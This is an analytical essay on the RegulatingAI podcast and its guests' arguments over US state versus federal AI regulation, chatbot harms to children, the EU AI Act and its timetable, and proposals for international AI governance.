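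The administration's record supports his argument. Liccardo (2026) complained in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that by May 2026 it had proposed to penalise states for AI safety laws, then suggested federal vetting that could stop the release of unsafe models, and then backed away from that too. Liccardo is a Democratic congressman and not a neutral observer, but a company or a state would struggle to plan around a policy that keeps changing.

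The best reply to Wiener came from another of Puri's guests, Nebraska's Republican attorney general, Mike Hilgers. He wanted federal regulation because AI is interstate commerce, and he warned that one aggressive state could set policy for the whole country. This is a serious objection because Nebraskans can't vote in California. It is weaker against SB 53 than against most laws, though, because requiring developers to publish documents and report incidents doesn't change the product Nebraskans use. It would be much stronger against a law that banned a model or dictated how developers train it.

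Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, also a Republican, disagreed. He told Puri that he had led 40 attorneys general against the ten-year ban because it would have left a regulatory vacuum, according to EIN Presswire's *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Warns of AI Risks to Children* (2026), a press release from Knowledge Networks. He accepted the need for a coherent federal framework but argued that, until one exists, states must be able to enforce their consumer protection, privacy and antitrust laws.

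Skrmetti's main example was RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. State attorneys general and the Justice Department alleged that landlords had used it to coordinate prices without talking to each other. Skrmetti's principle that collusion through an algorithm is still collusion seems plainly right. But the case relied on ordinary antitrust law and had federal help, so it doesn't show that states need special AI laws. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act could accept everything he said about RealPage, because the bill would leave generally applicable law in place. His worry about a vacuum is more persuasive for issues that existing law doesn't cover, such as which safety tests a developer should run.

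Matthew Platkin, a Democrat and former attorney general of New Jersey, argued more broadly that states often act first and so strengthen later national rules. *State vs Big Tech* (EIN Presswire, 2026), the podcast's press release, still lists him as attorney general. He had helped lead the 36 attorneys general who opposed preemption. He cited tobacco and opioids as examples. Both support his claim that states take the lead, but they are weaker evidence that states act quickly. States settled with the big tobacco companies in 1998, more than thirty years after the US Surgeon General warned that smoking causes lung cancer.

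Platkin thought existing consumer law covers a company that knows its product is harmful and calls it safe. He argued that without liability, companies will put speed and profit ahead of safety. He also wanted to reform or repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Repeal may be the wrong way to address chatbots, because a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system. There is a good argument that Section 230 never protected such answers, and repeal would mostly affect forums and social networks.

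Puri also interviewed Peter Goettler of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about markets as an alternative to regulation. Supporters of this approach generally argue that a company with a bad product loses customers, while rules written in advance raise costs for everyone and keep new competitors out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, said on Lawfare's podcast that AI is a national and global technology that state and local governments are regulating aggressively. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic, Albany, and the AI Backlash* (2026) treats AI policy as a question of control over how people may use AI and what it can say.

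Markets discipline companies when customers can judge the product and go elsewhere. They do much less for people who never chose the product, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video or a tenant whose landlord uses pricing software. Children are poor judges of a product designed to keep them talking. The libertarian case for preemption is also somewhat awkward, since it needs Washington to take power from governments closer to the people. Supporters usually answer that fifty sets of rules restrict liberty more than one does, but this is true only if the federal rules are light.

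In a January 2026 episode, Roy Austin, who built Meta's first civil rights team and now leads an AI initiative at Howard University's law school, discussed why self-regulation fails. He is a useful guest to hear alongside Goettler because he saw from the inside how a large company tried to restrain itself.

### Harm to children and other users

Hilgers wanted a national standard for AI in general, but he had not waited for one on child sexual abuse material. Laws on this subject developed around photographs of identifiable children. AI systems can now produce huge numbers of abuse images without photographing a particular child, and Hilgers told Puri that police and prosecutors could struggle even to investigate them under the old statutes. Nebraska responded with LB 383, which makes AI-generated abuse material a crime, Mukherjee reported.

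The main difficulty is constitutional, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, partly on the grounds that making it had not harmed a real child. Hilgers replied that AI models still cause harm because they learn from images of real children. This is a good argument when the training data contained abuse material, but it doesn't apply to every model, since a system can combine what it has learned from innocent pictures of children and legal pictures of adults. A law that also covers images altered from photographs of actual children has a firmer basis, because those children are identifiable victims.

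Hilgers also supported a letter in which 54 attorneys general asked Congress for an expert commission on AI and child exploitation. Mukherjee credits him with leading the effort, but the Nebraska Attorney General's Office says South Carolina led it. Hilgers was still wary of broader regulation because a badly designed law can do harm for decades, and he named an American children's privacy law as an example. But he also didn't want a "total free-for-all" for big technology companies.

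Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, was concerned about companion chatbots. She told Puri that social media had changed people's attention and that AI is changing their relationships, because a chatbot is always available and responds to emotion. Skrmetti made much the same point about children and said these chatbots can reinforce thoughts of self-harm.

According to Mukherjee, Carlton's interview included a finding that nearly half of high school students know someone who uses a chatbot for emotional connection. The number of students who use chatbots this way could be far smaller, since each student may know a hundred people. Carlton's point about scale doesn't depend on that figure. If hundreds of millions of people use a product, harming even a tiny percentage of them means harming a great many people.

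Chatbots can also help. Eight days before Carlton's episode, Puri released an interview with Karin Andrea-Stephan, co-founder of the AI mental health service Earkick. The episode's listed topics include why bans are the wrong answer. Skrmetti also saw promise in AI tutors and therapeutic chatbots. Carlton's proposal would allow such uses. She wants companies to have a duty of care and face product liability, as carmakers do. They could design a chatbot however they liked, but would have to pay for harm they should have foreseen.

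This is the theory behind the suit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a teenager, Sewell Setzer. In the Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*, the plaintiffs' side said they were combining product liability with consumer protection law. They argued that both companies could have foreseen the harm and had profited unjustly from young users' data.

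Product liability suits a fast-changing technology fairly well, because courts can judge designs that no legislator had imagined. It also requires less work from regulators than approval before release would. But a family can sue only after the death, and must prove that the chatbot caused it, which is hard when the young person was already unhappy. Liability hardly works for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for them. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a better remedy for the harms that Carlton described than for the attacks on power grids and the biological weapons that Wiener feared.

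Carlton also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, arguing that it would shift responsibility from developers to machines that nobody can punish or meaningfully sue. This is a strong objection to any law that would make an AI system liable in place of its developer. But a legislature could grant AI systems some form of legal status and still keep developers fully liable, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does.

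## European and international guests since 2025

Puri's European guests defended AI rules that already existed, while his American guests argued about who should write such rules. The European Parliament adopted the EU AI Act in March 2024, and some of the people who wrote it or now enforce it have appeared on the podcast. Guests from other regions have talked more about how countries could agree on common rules and what those rules would do for countries that build no leading models.

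### How the EU AI Act works

The Act bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and manipulation that seriously harms people. Some bans have exceptions. An employer may still detect emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a missing child or a terrorist suspect.

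High-risk systems are legal but carry the most duties. They include AI that sifts job applications, marks exams, assesses credit or helps decide asylum claims, and AI that keeps a regulated product such as a medical device safe. The developer must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so a person can oversee it. The system then gets a CE mark, like the one on European toys. The lawyer Christian Schröder said in Orrick's *What the EU AI Act Means for Global Businesses* that the EU expects clear rules and the mark to make AI easier to sell. But developers check their own systems for most of the listed uses, so the mark is weaker evidence than an independent test.

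Transparency duties apply more widely. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, and label deepfakes. The European Commission has written guidelines on these duties, which the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais discusses in IViR's *The AI Act's Watermarking Rules*. Senator Ricketts wanted something similar for the United States. Obernolte objected that malicious people will ignore the rule, which also applies in Europe.

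The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. This part resembles California's SB 53, but fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

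The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told researchers in her talk *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act* that the office's tools include codes of practice, a network of evaluators and a contract for outside help with safety testing. Because the office has to hire outside experts to check whether companies follow its guidance, it will probably depend on the companies' own test results for some time.

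The duties begin in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Duties | Start date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; two years later for models already on sale | No change |
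| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 for marking the output of systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

The case for postponement is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But postponement would leave people such as job applicants waiting up to 16 months longer for protection from a system that may already be rejecting them.

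### Whether Europe only regulates

In March 2025, Sioli, an economist by training, called the choice between regulation and innovation a false dilemma, according to RegulatingAI's *Balancing AI Governance & Innovation* (2025). She was responding to the common claim that America innovates while Europe regulates, which Congressman Auchincloss put more harshly when he described Europe to Puri as a "desert of innovation". The notes list her reasons: rules create trust, trust leads to adoption and investment, and "sandboxes" let start-ups test products under supervision. According to the notes, American and Korean companies were also joining the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to follow parts of the Act early.

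The argument from trust is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which has to justify what it buys. It is less plausible for consumer products, because ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months with no such law in force. The pledges are also modest evidence, since any company planning to sell in Europe would eventually have had to comply.

Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act and negotiated it with governments. He also argued from trust. Mukherjee reported that he asked Puri whether people want doctors to use untested systems for diagnosis. The question is a good one, but hiring software would have been a better example, because product safety law barely covered it. European medical device law already covered diagnostic software before the AI Act.

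Benifei was more candid at an event in September 2025, where he said he was "happy as a European to be less competitive on something" if certain values are respected in return (RegulatingAI, 2025). He was accepting the trade-off that Sioli calls false. His is also the sounder defence of the rules, because it holds even if a rule has slowed some product down. Europeans may sensibly prefer having no emotion recognition at work to having a thriving industry that sells it.

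He also said that the Act "regulates the developers everywhere in the world", since its rules apply to any product that enters the European market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, another of Puri's guests, named this pattern the Brussels Effect. It is strongest when making one version of a product for everyone costs less than making two. AI companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a model in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Benifei's claim therefore holds for companies that want European customers enough to comply.

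He worried more about enforcement than competition. He said the bans on emotion recognition, biometric cameras and subliminal manipulation would be one of the first tests, and that both the AI Office and national authorities need the means to act. He also thought institutions had done too little to teach the public about AI, though France and the Baltic states were ahead of the rest. Twenty-seven countries enforce much of the Act, so a company could face a well-staffed regulator in one and a regulator with almost no staff in another. This is a milder form of the patchwork that Puri's American guests complain about.

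Benifei's episode also covered intellectual property, a subject that another guest, the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, has worked on for years. Voss steered the EU's 2019 copyright directive through Parliament. It lets companies mine published works for data unless the owner opts out, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs. Mukherjee reported that on a later panel, the lawyer Pravin Anand told Puri that copyright arises when a work is created, without registration. Developers therefore have no complete register to check, and authors have no easy way to find out whether a model was trained on their books. The training data summary required by the Act helps only a little, because it need not list individual works. Voss has since pressed for fuller disclosure and for payment to authors.

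Bradford gives the best answer to the cliché about European regulation, though in an academic article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She blames Europe's lack of technology giants on a fragmented single market, scarce venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and trouble attracting foreign talent. Google and Amazon pulled ahead long before Europe had strict digital laws, which supports her argument. The AI Act could still do harm, because a small firm that already struggles to raise money will feel the cost of compliance more than Google does. Raquel Brízida Castro, a Portuguese legal scholar, has also discussed European regulation with Puri.

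Europe has begun to spend on AI as well as regulate it. Sioli presented the AI Continent Action Plan, which includes large computing centres called gigafactories, in Cornell Keynotes' *AI in the EU*. By November 2026 the EU planned seven of them for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. The American Stargate project alone was meant to cost more than ten times as much. American states also regulate a good deal, but Europe does invest less than the United States, and repealing the AI Act would not close that gap.

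### Four ideas for international rules

Puri wants a common global framework, and his guests have proposed very different ways to create one. Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at the University of Oxford, made the most ambitious proposal, for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the plan he described in RegulatingAI's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025), the United States and China would first sign an agreement, perhaps by 2028, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The agreement would then grow into a UN-backed agency with a director general, a board of governors and about 70 staff at the start.

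The first step is less far-fetched than it sounds, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But their statement included no way to check compliance. Robinson, who has worked on the ITER fusion project, pointed out that its members include the United States, China and Russia and share intellectual property. He also said ITER took 20 years to negotiate. At that pace, an AI agency would open in the mid-2040s. Rivals can share fusion research because nobody yet gets profit or a military advantage from it, which is not true of AI.

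RegulatingAI concedes in its account that algorithms are much harder to verify than uranium. Inspectors could still count advanced chips and visit data centres, which are hard to hide, but they would miss a stolen copy of a model or a more efficient way to train one. Whom the agency would inspect is a deeper problem. The IAEA mostly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections. An AI agency, by contrast, would need to begin with the two most powerful countries in AI.

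In RegulatingAI's *The Global Code* (2025), Robinson said he thinks they will agree "because they'll have to". Puri was just as confident, saying that nations that cooperated on nuclear safety in the Cold War "can certainly cooperate on AI". They can, but the nuclear precedent also includes the Cuban missile crisis, which came five years after the IAEA was founded.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, takes a more modest approach based on technical standards. Puri has interviewed its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, and Fred Werner, who runs its AI for Good programme. Cartwright writes in *AI for Good in a fragmented world*, an account of Werner's interview, that standards make systems work together across borders and can build security into their design. The ITU's members include 194 states and, unusually for a UN agency, over 1,000 companies.

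Engineers can agree on a standard even when their governments are quarrelling, which is a large advantage. But a standard is voluntary until a law or a customer requires it, and companies have the staff to attend the meetings where members write it. Standards are also better suited to questions such as how to mark a synthetic image than to whether police should scan a crowd. When a law relies on standards that arrive late, the law can be delayed too, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules.

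Werner also had business ties to Puri. The ITU and Knowledge Networks had teamed up by July 2025, when Puri was master of ceremonies on the last day of an AI for Good conference, according to The American Bazaar's *Knowledge Networks teams up with AI for Good to advance dialogue* (2025). Werner praised the RegulatingAI series in the same article. These ties make Puri unlikely to ask him whether the ITU is the right body for the job.

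Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, chairs the commission on the ethics of science at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. She led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Her episode covered how the recommendation influences national rules, according to RegulatingAI's *UNESCO’s AI Ethics Framework Ft. Prof. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2025).

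Under the recommendation, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and the systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted it, including China, and its weakness is that a government can sign it and carry on as before. It is more useful to a ministry that wants to write a law but has nobody with experience of doing so, because UNESCO also helps countries assess how prepared they are. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, so the recommendation will have little influence on the largest AI companies.

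Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, discussed how countries can control their own AI and still cooperate. The summary on Audible also mentions that fragmented regulation could backfire. In May 2026, Pierre-Alexandre Balland of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, warned that countries can't depend entirely on foreign AI for critical services and called open-source models essential, according to RegulatingAI (2026).

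The main objection, from Brookings (2026), is that no country can fully separate from the global research, supply chains and data that AI relies on. A French hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers still needs imported chips, but it can keep working if a foreign supplier raises prices or a foreign government orders a cut-off. This is probably the kind of independence most countries can afford. Cooperation is harder to reconcile with it, because each government that funds a national champion has a new reason to write rules that favour that company.

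The UN has since set up two bodies, both much weaker than Robinson's agency. Its independent scientific panel of 40 experts published its first report on 1 July 2026, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to UN News (2026). UNU-CPR's *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces the Dialogue to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members reached in 2024. Neither body can inspect a data centre or fine anyone. The nearest model is the UN's climate panel, which assesses evidence and leaves decisions to governments.

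The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, and the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The central difficulty, Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. Child protection came up repeatedly in Geneva, as it did among Puri's American guests. It may be the best place to start, because governments that disagree about nearly everything else could share methods for finding AI-generated abuse material.

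### Countries outside the main AI powers

In early 2026 Puri turned to countries that usually get their AI rules and products from elsewhere. On 29 January he released an interview with Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission. RegulatingAI's episode list shows that two Davos recordings followed in February, one about democracy in a multipolar world and one with Brian Poe on an AI framework for the Philippines. Puri then released short interviews from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

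The IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, gives Indian researchers and start-ups subsidised computing power and supports models in Indian languages. The CREATE AI Act would have offered American researchers similar help, but the bill stalled. India's budget would pay for only a small part of one leading company's data centres.

Maya Sherman, an innovation attaché at the Israeli embassy in India, praised the country for holding back from a general AI law. According to RegulatingAI (2026), India relies on advisory frameworks and a data protection act while it watches how other countries' rules work out, an approach she called "smart experimentation". As a diplomat, she has reason to speak well of her host country. Waiting can be wise when a technology changes this fast, but it counts as an experiment only if someone measures the harm in the meantime and has decided what would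 justify a law.

Sherman was more specific about who might be harmed. AI could displace the many Indians who work informally, with no contract or benefits. European rules on hiring software would do little for a street vendor or a day labourer, because no employer screens them. She described training programmes in which farmers used AI for weather prediction, crop monitoring and advice in their own languages. She mainly recommended investing in models for languages other than English. Puri had raised the same worry about language in 2024.

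Werner told Puri that the focus of the summits had changed too, from safety at the first one, in Britain, to investment and competitiveness in South Korea and France, and then to practical impact in India. He cited Kenya's mobile money as an example of how a poorer country can skip a stage of development. The example is encouraging, but mobile money runs on cheap phones and simple text messages, while advanced AI needs chips, electricity and skilled people that many countries lack. The shift away from safety also has a drawback, because the dangers that dominated the first summit remain.

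### The Club de Madrid partnership

Many of the former presidents and prime ministers on the podcast come through Club de Madrid, a forum of democratic former heads of state and government. According to Puri's award entry, policy ideas from the podcast led to the partnership. RegulatingAI and Club de Madrid held a roundtable in New York on 23 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The announcement by RegulatingAI (2025), which ran on the Associated Press website labelled as paid content, listed four former leaders, including Danilo Türk of Slovenia and Stefan Löfven of Sweden.

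RegulatingAI's *World Leaders Call for Urgent Action on Democratic AI Governance at UNGA80* (2025) reports that the participants wanted rules based on human rights and risk, with audits to prevent misuse, and said AI should be a public good. Löfven said more bluntly that there was "no full control" of AI and that it was already concentrating power. Former leaders can talk this way because they no longer have to attract investment, which also makes their agreement less significant.

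A webinar followed on 12 May 2026, which RegulatingAI publicised in June. Oby Ezekwesili, a former Nigerian education minister, warned that without investment in skills and infrastructure, Africa could end up only consuming AI made elsewhere. She proposed a minimum set of global principles, with each country free to decide the rest, RegulatingAI reported. Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, preferred to go sector by sector. The six priorities in RegulatingAI's *Regulating AI and Club de Madrid Co-Host Global Webinar* (2026) combine the two:

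- a coalition for democratic AI governance, open to governments, companies and civil society;
- help with infrastructure, skills and public-sector capacity in the global South;
- trial rules for healthcare, elections, public services and education;
- talks on military AI, including autonomous weapons and cybersecurity;
- a minimum global baseline of human rights, transparency and non-discrimination;
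- a campaign to teach the public about AI.

No government had signed up to the list, and it has no budget. The trials are the most practical item, since a health ministry could start one without waiting for a treaty. The military talks would fill a gap, because the EU AI Act exempts military systems. But the organisers meant to follow up on the priorities in Geneva, where the UN Dialogue covers only non-military AI.

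Mehdi Jomaa, the former Tunisian prime minister on RegulatingAI's advisory board, spoke at the webinar as a member of Club de Madrid. The podcast has also interviewed him about AI governance and voices from the global South. The board helps to choose guests, so his appearance isn't independent evidence that the podcast attracts world leaders. The arrangement isn't scandalous, though, and a former leader of a small country can offer a perspective that a Californian executive can't.

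In a more concrete joint episode released in June 2026, Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19, and Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru, discussed AI in medicine. Jha said the Food and Drug Administration was built to judge a product at one moment, while AI systems keep changing, according to RegulatingAI's *Sanjay Puri Talks Healthcare, Governance & Biosecurity* (2026). This complicates Puri's favourite comparison between AI and drugs. Jha somewhat overstated the problem, since the agency can approve a plan for future updates in advance, but he is right that approval before release is not enough. He wanted checks for bias and continued monitoring once a product is in use.

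Jha, who grew up in rural Bihar, thought AI could give health workers there much of the knowledge of a doctor at a leading medical school. Sagasti agreed that it could widen access, but he wanted systems trained on local data because diseases differ by region. Jha also called AI-enabled biological weapons one of the most underrated threats, and said governments should prioritize rapid detection and vaccines over trying to stop the technology. Although he runs BioRadar, a company building a detection system, his advice makes sense because early warning would also help against natural outbreaks. But detection begins only after people are infected, so it doesn't justify neglecting prevention.

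Puri recorded interviews at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. At least two of them appeared on The CAIO Podcast, his other AI show, which is aimed at executives. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, spoke about public trust and multilingual AI in *The Future of Responsible AI*. Alissa Starzak, chief legal officer of the internet company Cloudflare, discussed liability and sovereign AI in *Who's Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?*. These topics would have suited *RegulatingAI* just as well, so anyone following Puri's international interviews now needs to check both feeds.
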